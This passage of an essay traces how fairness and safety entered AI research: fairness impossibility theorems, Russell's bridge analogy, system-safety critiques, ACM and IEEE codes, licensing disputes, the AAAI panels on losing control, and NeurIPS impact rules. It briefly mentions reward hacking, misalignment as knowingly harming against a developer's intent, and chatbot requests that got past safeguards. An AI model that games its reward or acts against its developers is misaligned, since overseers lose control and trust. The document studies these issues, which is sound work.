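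Suppose a tool gives each person in groups A and B either a high or a low score. In both groups, 60 percent of the people with a high score reoffend and 20 percent of those with a low score do, so the tool is calibrated. But 50 of the 100 people in group A reoffend, compared with 30 of the 100 in group B, so the groups have different base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 75 people, 45 reoffend | 25 people, 15 reoffend |
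| Low score | 25 people, 5 reoffend | 75 people, 15 reoffend |
| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Adjusting the tool cannot make both error rates equal while high scores stay 60 percent reliable. At that level, every three correct high scores come with two false ones. If the tool caught 90 percent of reoffenders in group B, as it does in group A, it would give 27 correct high scores and 18 false ones. Those 18 are 26 percent of the group's non-reoffenders, still far below group A's 60 percent. Chouldechova expressed the relationship as

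false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate),

where *p* is the base rate and PPV is the share of high scores that are correct. If PPV is the same in both groups and *p* differs, the two error rates cannot both match. In her data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the base rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. Recorded reoffending also depends on whom the police arrest, so discrimination may have affected those figures.

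Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result for scores that express probabilities. Calibrated scores can have the same average for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups, only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Even meeting all these conditions approximately requires that one of those two cases nearly hold. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

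Reviewers could check Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that certain fairness conditions generally conflict without having any interest in criminal justice, and this made fairness easier to recognize as technical work. The proof does not establish which condition a court should give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues made no recommendation. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

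A formal target can also mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that a tool can sometimes lower a group's false positive rate by making worse predictions about its members. The rate also falls when more people who will not reoffend enter the pool. If the tool wrongly flagged 30 of 50 harmless people in group A, and the police then arrested another 50 harmless people who all got low scores, the rate would drop from 60 to 30 percent, and nobody would be better off. Amodei and colleagues had warned of a similar weakness in reward functions, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target.

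### Russell's bridge

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, argued that safety is part of what it means to build AI. He drew a comparison with civil engineering, where building a bridge already means building one that stays up, so engineers don't treat that as a separate activity.

Russell argued that a more capable system pursues its objective more thoroughly, so if the objective is slightly wrong, greater capability can make the result worse. His example, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a machine with the goal of making paperclips that turns the planet into a junkyard of them. Such a machine is a failed piece of AI, however clever it is. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell proposed that the field aim for systems "provably aligned" with human values.

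Russell's argument makes safety a standard for all AI research, while Amodei and colleagues had presented it as a set of topics. The two views can conflict, because a conference that fully accepted Russell's might ask every author about safety and see little need for a separate safety track.

The main objection is that AI researchers lack the specifications that bridge builders have. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes what a bridge specification contains. The designer simulates the bridge under varied conditions and requires that the force on every part of every steel beam stay below a threshold, with a safety factor, such as 3, to allow for uncertainty. The steel manufacturer can supply good figures for the beams' strength. Nobody can supply such figures for a cleaning robot's behavior in an unfamiliar building, and people may not agree on how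 much damage is acceptable.

Bridges and AI differ in degree. Past records leave the probability of an extreme storm uncertain, and traffic may react to a swaying bridge in ways nobody foresaw. According to the 2020 paper, such feedback will probably be harder to handle in AI, especially when a system learns by interacting with people. The paper proposes placing the designer within a safety culture, since someone has to judge whether a safety factor of 3 is enough.

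Russell accepted part of the objection, but he saw the lack of a specification as a reason to build AI differently. He told Quanta that human values may always remain somewhat mysterious, and that no general proof can cover a program that can rewrite itself into any other program. He hoped to adapt proofs about air traffic control, which hold as long as real aircraft stay within conservative assumptions about their acceleration. In a later interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he called for "well-founded" AI, whose knowledge, goals and behavior researchers can rigorously understand, in place of the "completely mysterious" systems that large companies build.

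A more modest version of the comparison with engineering is about testing. *Why They're Worried* (2023) draws on interviews with people who signed an open letter that year calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. One of them, Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge wouldn't "just build a bridge and let the public try it". A company can test a system before releasing it without having a complete definition of safety.

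### What critics thought the formulas left out

Computer scientists make a problem manageable by abstraction, choosing what to represent and ignoring the rest. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that what researchers ignore often determines whether an outcome is fair. They described five traps. Researchers may study a risk score without the judge who reads it, or move a tool into a setting it does not suit. They may assume that a formula captures everything people mean by fairness, or overlook how a tool changes the institution that adopts it. They may also fail to ask whether the problem needs a technical solution.

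Some of the formal work already connected statistical errors in risk scores to time in prison. Chouldechova modeled a sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. With penalties of three years and one year, the people in group A who would not reoffend would serve about 11 months longer on average than their counterparts in group B. But the model assumes that judges follow the score mechanically, the sort of omission Selbst and colleagues had in mind. They wanted researchers to include people and institutions in the system they study, which is compatible with using mathematics.

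Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, made a similar criticism of the safety agenda. For three of the five problems, they found a real case that fitted the definition and examined what the definition failed to address. They argued that the agenda neglected engineering practice and that a wider group of people should help decide what a system must do. The second point is important because the 2016 definition of an accident compares the result with what the designer had in mind. Under that definition, a system that does exactly what its designer wanted but harms people who never agreed to it has not caused an accident.

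System-safety engineers, who work on aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices, have a related complaint. Nancy Leveson of MIT, a leading figure in the field, treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, so accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from this tradition. If a robot broke a vase, an engineer trained in system safety would ask why it was working near the vase, who could have stopped it, and whether anyone had reported any earlier breakages.

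The charge that AI researchers ignored this discipline is only partly fair. Amodei and colleagues recommended formal verification, practical testing and isolating an agent from its reward signal. They also wrote that a general method for avoiding side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each product might fail. But their five problems concern objectives and learning, not how an organization runs a system.

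*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that some methods from software safety engineering apply to AI, but that developers cannot rely on them alone. An engineer can check ordinary software against its written instructions, whereas much of a learned model's behavior comes from training. Some safety engineers also know little about AI. In August 2024, on a system-safety mailing list, a contributor to the thread *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"* complained that, of the people they knew who worked on AI safety standards, perhaps only one or two had any experience with AI before they started.

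Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They would judge each project by how well it prevents harm, whichever discipline its methods came from. By that standard, both the vase experiment and a study of how judges use risk scores could count as AI safety.

### How newer agendas specify safety

Policymakers began to define safety for themselves, and their definitions differed. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill. The blueprint follows conventional safety science, where the goal is to keep risks acceptable during normal use, and it counts discrimination as one of those risks. The bill focuses on mass casualties and severe financial damage, so a model could satisfy one and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that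 lets different groups work together without agreeing on exactly what it means.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) divided the risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people and systems. They concentrated on misuse and on misalignment, which they defined as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They set mistakes aside, largely because they expected standard safety engineering, including testing, to make severe ones rare. Some reward hacking now falls under misalignment, but other accidents that the 2016 agenda had treated as machine learning problems are again left to safety engineers.

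*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of researchers, divides safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. The last category covers some of what system-safety engineers had found missing. AAAI's alignment track also covers superhuman systems, which Amodei and colleagues had thought it more productive to leave aside in 2016.

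## Professional codes, standards and licensing

Agenda papers can persuade researchers to take up safety but can't oblige them to, whereas professional societies have tried to create an obligation. In its 1972 code, ACM asked members to consider the public's health, privacy and general welfare in their work. ACM (1992) made "Avoid harm to others" a numbered principle and, in another principle, asked members to analyze the possible risks of computer systems.

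ACM members therefore had a stated duty to prevent harm 24 years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, but they didn't necessarily see it as part of their technical work. When ACM's president, Cherri Pancake, introduced the next version of the code (ACM, 2018), she recalled that in 1992 "many of us saw computing work as purely technical".

### What changed between 1992 and 2018

ACM revised its code of ethics because computers had come to be used in pacemakers, courts and hiring. *Making a Positive Impact*, which presented the first draft of the revision, adds that many recent questions to ACM's ethics committee were about AI, machine learning and robotics.

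| | 1992 code | 2018 code |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of harm | Injury or negative consequences, such as loss of information or property | Negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones, including mental injury and damage to reputation |
| Deliberate harm | Forbids uses of computing that harm users, the public, employees or employers | Those responsible must ensure that the harm is ethically justified and keep it to a minimum |
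| Accepted practice | Members must follow accepted standards for design and testing | Members should follow best practice unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to |
| Dangers to report | Signs of serious personal or social damage | Any sign of a risk that might result in harm |
| Machine learning | No mention | "Extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate risks |

ACM's 2018 code is broader than its 1992 code but not always stricter. ACM gives a hypothetical case in which security specialists write a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy the servers of a company that knowingly hosts criminals' software. The 1992 wording appears to forbid this. Under the 2018 code, the specialists may argue that the damage serves the public good, provided they try to spare the company's honest customers.

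In two sentences on machine learning, ACM asks for extraordinary care and says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently as people use it, or not deploy it. A company could satisfy this by releasing an unpredictable chatbot and checking it every month. ACM doesn't define extraordinary care or name a test the chatbot must pass. The passage also concerns systems in use, so it gives little guidance to a researcher who publishes a learning algorithm and leaves others to build the product.

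A less noticed ACM principle covers systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Where no suitable standards of care exist, ACM says computing professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed". For an AI system that hospitals or governments depend on, this comes close to making safety research a professional obligation.

### What happens to a member who ignores the code

In 1992 ACM described adherence to its code of ethics as "largely a voluntary matter" and reserved expulsion for gross misconduct. According to *Making a Positive Impact*, this reflected ACM's decision that year to put educating members ahead of monitoring them. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that ACM preferred to talk to people and had disciplined or expelled few of them under the old code.

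ACM's enforcement procedure in 2022 was more formal. Anyone could file a complaint against a member, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee could decline it. Otherwise ACM made a preliminary inquiry, and the chair could recommend a penalty, which could be a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or publications, or expulsion. A member who disagreed could get a hearing before ACM's governing council, which could find a violation only if it judged one more likely than not. Three-quarters of all council members had to support the decision, unless the accused member had accepted a hearing before a panel of three. The proceedings were largely confidential. ACM has since set up a committee to decide appeals, which used to go to the president.

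ACM has about 100,000 members. In the years after 2018 it received only 5 to 10 complaints a year under the code, and 2 to 5 of those were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. A person harmed by a company's software has little reason to think of complaining to the programmer's professional society, so few complaints don't necessarily mean that members behave well.

The penalties also fall unevenly. SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on how people use computers, warns that violations can lead to lifetime bans from some activities. Losing access to ACM's venues would be serious for an academic who publishes at ACM conferences such as FAccT, but it could have little effect on a machine learning engineer, because ACM doesn't run NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

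### Why software engineers don't need a license

States can enforce professional rules through licensing. In the United States, becoming a licensed professional engineer usually requires an accredited degree, four years of experience, references from other licensed engineers and passing scores on two exams. The state can fine engineers or revoke their licenses if they practice beyond their competence.

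Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, and its engineering board asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define the examination. In May 1999 ACM's council voted to oppose licensing as premature. In June 2000 ACM left the committee it shared with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing.

ACM voted against licensing mainly because nobody knew how to write a suitable test. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column explaining the vote, reports that the Texas board wanted licenses "to assure the public safety". An advisory panel asked whether any examination could show that a person's programs would never endanger the public, and concluded that none could. Structural engineers can sign off on a building because building codes exist, but no equivalent existed for programs. Critics of Stuart Russell's comparison between AI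 and bridges later made much the same point about specifications.

No examination guarantees that a civil engineer's bridges will never fall down. In *Licensing Software Engineers*, Frailey (1999) noted that a college degree guarantees nothing either, and that medical licenses improve a patient's odds without ruling out bad doctors. He argued that licensing would force the field to define what its practitioners need to know, and give customers a legal standard to appeal to when software failed. He also warned that if computing professionals refused to take part, people who knew less about software would write the rules.

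ACM asked a task force chaired by John Knight and the system-safety engineer Nancy Leveson to study safety-critical software in more detail. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, Knight and Leveson reported the task force's unanimous conclusion that licensing would be neither practical nor effective. The first of the licensing examinations covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying for it would leave little time for computer science. Examiners revised the tests about every three years, which was too slow for computing. After legal challenges to subjective grading, they had also switched entirely to multiple-choice questions, which Knight and Leveson thought could not measure skill in building safe systems.

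The most damaging objection to the Texas licensing scheme was that it would have covered consultants but not company employees, such as those who program pacemakers. Nearly every state exempts engineers who work for a company, and companies produce almost all safety-critical software.

The dispute was partly about territory. Engineering bodies in Canada had sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for offering a software engineering program outside its engineering school. *Not Now, Not Like This* calls the political question "Who owns the word 'engineer'" and suggests that bodies dependent on license fees saw programmers as a source of growth. In Gieryn's terms, the engineering bodies were attempting expansion and ACM was protecting its autonomy. ACM had an interest in the outcome, but its objections to the examination and the exemptions were largely right, and anyone could check them.

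Canada went ahead with licensing, and the results support Frailey's warning. By 2002 Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialized in software. Most of the country's new licensees came from related branches of engineering, and few had any training in computer science.

In the United States, supporters of licensing finally got a dedicated software engineering exam in 2013. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists the sponsors as the society itself, the Texas board and two parts of IEEE. IEEE's involvement put the two big computing societies on opposite sides. In April 2017 the exam had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture. NCEES, the council that runs the engineering exams, counted 81 candidates in five sittings and ended the exam after April 2019.

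IEEE-USA InSight blamed the low numbers on the general engineering examination that candidates had to pass first, for which many good software engineers had no preparation. An NCEES official told NSPE that few people will take a test for a profession the state boards don't regulate. The numbers therefore show that hardly anyone wanted a license that no employer or law required, not that a good test was impossible.

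David Parnas, a software engineering researcher who has long supported licensing, reaches the opposite conclusion to ACM. In *Software Engineering*, Parnas (2021) argues that a profession needs a licensing authority, accredited degrees and laws that reserve certain work for license holders. He calls such laws "demand-side legislation" and thinks licensing is almost inconsequential without them. He would also replace the contested list of what an engineer must know with a list of what an engineer must be able to do, since facts about software tools go out of date within a few years. As an example of the harm from doing nothing, he cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose badly designed software people blame for two crashes that killed hundreds.

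### Does a code make something engineering?

ACM's code of ethics binds its individual members, not the companies that decide whether to release a product. Suppose a company decides to release a chatbot without testing whether it will help a user plan a poisoning, and the engineer in charge, an ACM member, goes along with it. If a colleague files a complaint and it succeeds, the engineer may lose their membership but keep their job, and the chatbot may still go on sale as planned. If the engineer never joined ACM, there is no case.

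An American license would change little by itself, because the engineer works for a company and is probably exempt. Under the system Parnas wants, the law could require a licensed engineer to approve the chatbot, and an engineer who approved it carelessly could lose the right to practice. That would give the engineer a reason to withhold approval and the company a reason to take the objection seriously. It would also require a decision about which tests a competent engineer must run, and in 1999 ACM thought nobody could make that decision.

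Unlicensed work can still be engineering. Knight and Leveson reported that about 40 percent of American civil engineers had licenses in 2001, and only 10 percent of electrical engineers, but the unlicensed electrical engineers are still considered engineers. People recognize electrical engineering by its methods and results, and a code of ethics adds a statement of what its practitioners owe the public. ACM's code can support the claim that safety is a professional duty, but it can't establish whether a particular safety paper is good technical work.

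A professional code can carry weight without licensing where clients care about membership. In Britain the law doesn't reserve the title "engineer", and civil engineers show their standing largely through the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE). In April the institution overhauled its code of conduct, partly because of the rise of AI (ICE, 2026), so the bridge builders Russell mentions now have a code revised with AI in mind, whether or not AI developers belong to a professional society.

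### Turning a value into a requirement

Professional codes require engineers to avoid harm, but don't turn that duty into something they can build or test. IEEE standard 7000 sets out a procedure that is meant to do this. The hospital chatbot below is an invented example.

1. **Explore the context.** The team describes how the system will work and whom it will affect. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, that includes patients, relatives who type on their behalf, and the nurses who deal with the consequences.
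2. **Find and rank the values.** The team asks these people what good or harm the chatbot might do, what it might do to their character, and which duties it might breach. The three questions come from utilitarian, virtue and duty-based ethics. Suppose patients' health comes out first and privacy second. Senior managers have to commit themselves to the ranking.
3. **Write requirements.** The team turns each value into an ethical value requirement, such as "a patient in danger must reach a person quickly". It then derives a system requirement that engineers can test, for instance that the chatbot passes any message about an overdose to a nurse within 60 seconds.
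4. **Design against the risks.** The team asks how the system could fail to meet the requirement. A patient may describe an overdose without using the word, or write at night when no nurse is on duty. The team adds safeguards and checks whether they work.
5. **Keep the process open.** Throughout the project, the team records its decisions and shares enough information for the people affected to understand them.

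An engineer can now trace the 60-second rule back to a value and the people who raised it. This is ordinary requirements engineering with an unusual starting point, and it partly addresses the criticism that researchers choose a formula and forget the institution around it.

But the standard doesn't specify any numbers. Another hospital could choose ten minutes, rank cost above privacy, or consult the wrong patients and still follow every step. An auditor can confirm that the team followed the process, but that doesn't show the chatbot is safe. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the text in 2022, which made it easier for buyers around the world to cite in contracts.

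### AAAI and the fear of losing control

While ACM and IEEE wrote rules for computing in general, AAAI had to decide what to say about a fear specific to its own field, that people might lose control of intelligent machines. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to the brief AAAI published, the panel was to examine "the myths and potential realities" of such fears. Horvitz said in Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried* that AAAI would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later "given the rising voice of the technorati".

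The program for the *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009) lists a panel of 25 participants in three subgroups. Horvitz later said that one studied near-term concerns, another more speculative long-term outcomes, and the third law and ethics. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed limits on recombinant DNA research in 1975.

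Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly design ever more capable machines. The panelists also doubted that there would be a large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and why scientists felt comfortable. But they also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Seven years later, Amodei and colleagues similarly set aside alarming forecasts and took up related technical problems.

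Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, wrote in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. This fits the explanation that researchers' views changed because AI systems improved, though it is one participant's account. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that long-running series of reports on AI and society back to the panel.

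AAAI then ran a special track on "Safe and Robust AI" at its 2023 annual conference, renamed it "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI" in 2024, and introduced the alignment track in 2025. In April 2023, current and former leaders of the society published a letter on its website that encouraged "integrating topical tracks on responsibilities and ethics into flagship conferences", as AAAI had already done for safety that year.

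A second presidential panel reported in March 2025. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), it had 24 members led by Francesca Rossi and drew on a survey of 475 researchers. AAAI (2025) devoted one of the report's 17 chapters to "AI Ethics & Safety" and another to artificial general intelligence. The ethics and safety chapter describes ethical and safety risks as connected and increasingly urgent, and concludes that the technical and regulatory means to deal with them are still missing. The society, which in 2009 had planned to reassure the public, now listed AI safety among the field's main research topics, alongside reasoning and hardware.

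Some researchers wanted a society of their own. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell leads, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI in the city, and its second there a year later. Its name refers to both AI safety and AI ethics, whose researchers had mostly published separately. The conference gives safety researchers a venue somewhat like FAccT and AIES, which ethics researchers gained in 2018. Like ACM, the association cannot stop a company from releasing a product, but conference organizers can refuse a paper. In 2018, ACM's Future of Computing Academy, a group of early-career members, proposed that peer reviewers use that power to make authors discuss the harm their work might do.

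## Conference rules on societal impact, 2018 to 2026

In a March 2018 blog post, ACM's Future of Computing Academy proposed that reviewers require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts", good and bad, and to support their claims about those impacts. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) reprinted the post as *It's Time to Do Something*. The academy's members complained that computer scientists praised the benefits of their work in papers, grant applications and press releases but almost never mentioned the negative effects. They likened this to medical researchers writing about a treatment's benefits and ignoring its side effects.

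Hecht and colleagues left the meaning of "reasonable" open. As a first test, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. They also invited reviewers to start with the next paper in their pile and to cite the post as justification.

Under this proposal, reviewers could reject a paper for leaving out the harm it might do, but not for the harm itself. The post gives the example of a paper that predicts illness from people's behavior and use of social media. Reviewers would reject the paper if it described the benefits of early diagnosis but left out the dangers to do with privacy and insurance. If it covered those dangers properly, a conference should publish it, even if everyone agreed that it would do more harm than good. Hecht and colleagues instead wanted universities to count a pattern of antisocial research against tenure candidates,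 and grant reviewers to be very critical of projects likely to hurt the taxpayers who paid for them.

Hecht and colleagues expected four objections. The first was that nobody can predict how people will use a technology, to which they replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. The second was that authors and reviewers would disagree about which effects are bad, but in many cases authors only had to list the effects. The third was that some papers would suffer unfairly while standards developed, which Hecht and colleagues accepted and expected to experience themselves. The fourth was that authors might copy boilerplate from one paper to the next, which Hecht and colleagues thought was still better than silence. This last reply is the least convincing, because a reader who sees a stock paragraph about harm may assume that somebody has thought about the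 matter.

Gibney (2018) called the proposal controversial in a news report for *Nature*. In the same report, Hecht warned that people might otherwise look back harshly on computer science researchers, as they do on those in the oil and tobacco industries.

### The NeurIPS requirement of 2020

In February 2020 NeurIPS became one of the first large AI conferences to adopt a rule on societal impact. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to add a statement of their work's potential broader impact, both positive and negative. The statement didn't count toward the eight-page limit. Separately, the organizers reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. Their examples were work that creates or reinforces unfair bias and work whose primary purpose is harm or injury.

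The organizers hadn't settled the details when they announced the rule. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) that the statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, to protect authors' anonymity during review, which meant reviewers would not have seen them. But NeurIPS (2020), in its answers to authors' questions, told them to include the statement in their submissions.

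NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) required reviewers to say whether a paper adequately addressed its broader impact (yes, no or partially) and whether it raised ethical concerns. Reviewers who had ethical concerns were to leave their score unchanged. If the area chair shared those concerns, people with expertise in both ethics and machine learning would examine the paper. Littman said that such a paper would need a positive assessment from these specialists to be accepted, which would have given them more power than NeurIPS's ethics reviewers have now.

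A poor impact statement carried little risk, because NeurIPS assured authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of the statement. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the discussion did not apply, and NeurIPS supplied a sentence they could use to say they foresaw no consequences for society.

NeurIPS recommended the academy's post to authors as guidance but took nearly the opposite position on rejection. Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to reject papers that ignored harm and accept harmful papers that discussed the harm honestly. NeurIPS would not reject a paper for discussing harm badly, but it could reject one for being harmful. It turned down four papers after ethics review that year, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021).

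### Arguments for and against the statement

Prunkl and colleagues compared the new rule with older checks on research. Institutional review boards, which must usually approve studies of human subjects in advance, focus mainly on harm to the participants. Funding agencies ask about the wider effects of research before it begins, but mostly about the benefits. NeurIPS asked about both benefits and harms to society, but only after the research was finished, when an author who noticed a serious danger would already have built the system.

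The most common complaint was that researchers cannot foresee how others will use their work. Prunkl and colleagues partly agreed, because one machine learning method can have a vast range of applications, and even social scientists trained for the task find the effects hard to predict. They described a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers applying for grants had to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Most listed minor risks, such as laboratory safety risks. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who dealt with larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

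The experiment suggests that a requirement without guidance produces little foresight. It also suggests asking researchers for what they know and outside specialists don't, such as where a method fails and what it could be adapted to do. In the imagined paper on poisoning advice, the researchers can't predict who will misuse a chatbot, but they know which requests got past its safeguards.

NeurIPS let theorists opt out of discussing societal impact, which addressed the objection that a proof has no direct effect on anyone. Hecht and colleagues had been less willing to exempt general-purpose work. They wanted researchers who develop data storage and graphics processors to discuss privacy, because cheap storage and fast processing had encouraged companies to keep everything they could learn about their users. That link is real, but it is the same for almost every paper on storage, so many papers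 would repeat the same paragraph. The exemption seems sensible unless a theoretical result makes a particular use easier.

Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute, an AI research center in Toronto, told VentureBeat that the rule would "lead to trivialization of important issues". Prunkl and colleagues took this danger seriously. They noted that few people would ask ethicists to attach a statement on whether a computer can feasibly calculate a definition of fairness, so it may be just as odd to ask computer scientists for a page of ethics. Reviewers have the same difficulty. Aging with Dignity's *Who Should Stop Unethical AI Research?* quotes the information scientist Katie Shilton, who thought reviewers were well placed to notice problems because they know the technology, but pointed out that many computer scientists have no training in research ethics.

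Prunkl and colleagues cited studies showing that even experienced ethics boards often reach very different decisions, although their task is narrower than predicting effects on society. They also described a 2015 dispute at SIGCOMM, an ACM conference on computer networks, over a paper whose researchers had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people who did not know they were taking part. After long debate, the committee published the paper with a note at the top about the controversy. Prunkl and colleagues concluded that ethical oversight works less well when a community hasn't yet agreed on its standards. They recommended published criteria and outside experts, and noted that NeurIPS's organizers had praised the quality of the experts' assessments in 2020.

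Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, told VentureBeat that leaving the subject to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She argued that AI companies turn research into products so quickly that researchers need to think about how their work will be used before they publish it. Raji and Grosse can both be partly right, because researchers should report risks they notice without waiting for a specialist, but specialists should decide whether the work is safe.

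Opponents also feared that the rule would bring politics into science. Prunkl and colleagues listed this among the possible harms, warning that researchers might split along political or institutional lines. Joe Redmon, co-creator of the object-detection system YOLO, had given up computer vision research because of its possible dangers. He said he had once believed the myth that science is apolitical, and that almost no facial recognition research would get published if people took its broader impact seriously. Opponents could quote the second remark to support their fear of politicization.

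Defenders of the rule could reply that a paper promising cheaper medicine or safer roads already makes a claim about society, and that asking about harms only completes that claim. This is a good defense of disclosure but a weaker one of NeurIPS's power to reject papers, because rejection requires someone to decide which biases are unfair and how much harm is too much.

Some of these objections resemble what Gieryn called protection of autonomy. The opt-out for theory depends on much the same distinction between knowledge and its uses that the National Academy of Sciences drew in 1982. But here the rule came from other researchers, not a government, which Prunkl and colleagues call "governance from within". Researchers who regulate themselves can also argue that a government has less need to step in.

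Prunkl and colleagues thought the statements could help policymakers spot problems earlier and show where AI researchers disagreed about risks. They weren't sure that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Authors facing a deadline have good reason to spend their last hours on experiments, and company employees have good reason to mention only risks that don't threaten the business. The organizers also hadn't explained whether the statements were meant to make authors think, inform readers or expose unethical research. Prunkl and colleagues wanted the organizers to choose a purpose, publish examples and offer prizes for good statements.

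### From a statement to a checklist and a code

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory impact statement after one year. From 2021, authors had to complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues note in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022) that the conference still encouraged an impact statement but asked authors to focus on negative effects, so they no longer had to balance each danger with a benefit.

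NeurIPS also published its first ethics guidelines in 2021. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) described the previous year as an experiment and acknowledged that there had been no public guidelines on which practices and outcomes were ethically relevant. The committee, which included machine learning researchers, AI ethics researchers and two legal scholars, started from the guidance given to ethics reviewers in 2020. So when NeurIPS rejected papers on ethical grounds in the first year, authors had only the brief wording of the call to guide them.

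The guidelines covered the effects of research on society and the conduct of research separately. On societal effects, authors were to consider whether a method could, for example, directly help someone injure living beings or seriously damage the environment. On research conduct, they were to explain whether their data identified anyone or contained bias. The guidelines on conduct avoided much of the 2020 dispute because a reviewer can check a consent form more easily than a prediction about society. NeurIPS also kept a separate review process for papers flagged on ethical grounds.

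By 2023, the checklist question on impact was mild. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (Jessica, 2024) quotes its opening words, "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". Authors then had to state whether they had discussed negative effects, answering yes, no or not applicable, with an explanation where needed.

The Code of Ethics that NeurIPS introduced in 2023 is firmer in places. In the 2026 handbook version, NeurIPS asks authors to consider whether their technology could foreseeably injure or kill people through direct application, side effects or misuse, and to think about discrimination, fraud, political manipulation and pollution. Most of the code covers matters to consider or disclose, but it includes a few prohibitions. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits work that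 builds on or facilitates illegal activity. It can investigate a paper even after the conference and withdraw its published status.

The code covers much of what both AI ethics and AI safety researchers study, but it does not mention the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. It fits the imagined poisoning paper well. The code would require the researchers to consider misuse of their test questions and, if the tests exposed a security flaw in a company's chatbot, to follow the company's procedure for reporting it.

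NeurIPS has made the statement optional but can now penalize some omissions more severely than in 2020. Its 2026 handbook gives two examples of a clear ethical problem: a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, and a paper that fails to discuss its method's dual uses, for good or for harm. In the second case, the conference may request changes to the final version, or it may reject the paper and suggest submitting it elsewhere. Under the same handbook, answering "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject, and reviewers should generally reward authors for being open about negative effects. How much an omission matters therefore depends heavily on the reviewers and the area chair.

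Authors also have less space to discuss harm than in 2020, when they could put the impact statement on an extra page. They may now discuss harm anywhere in the paper, but the discussion has to fit within the page limit, so a paragraph on misuse leaves less room for results.

### ICML, ICLR and ACL

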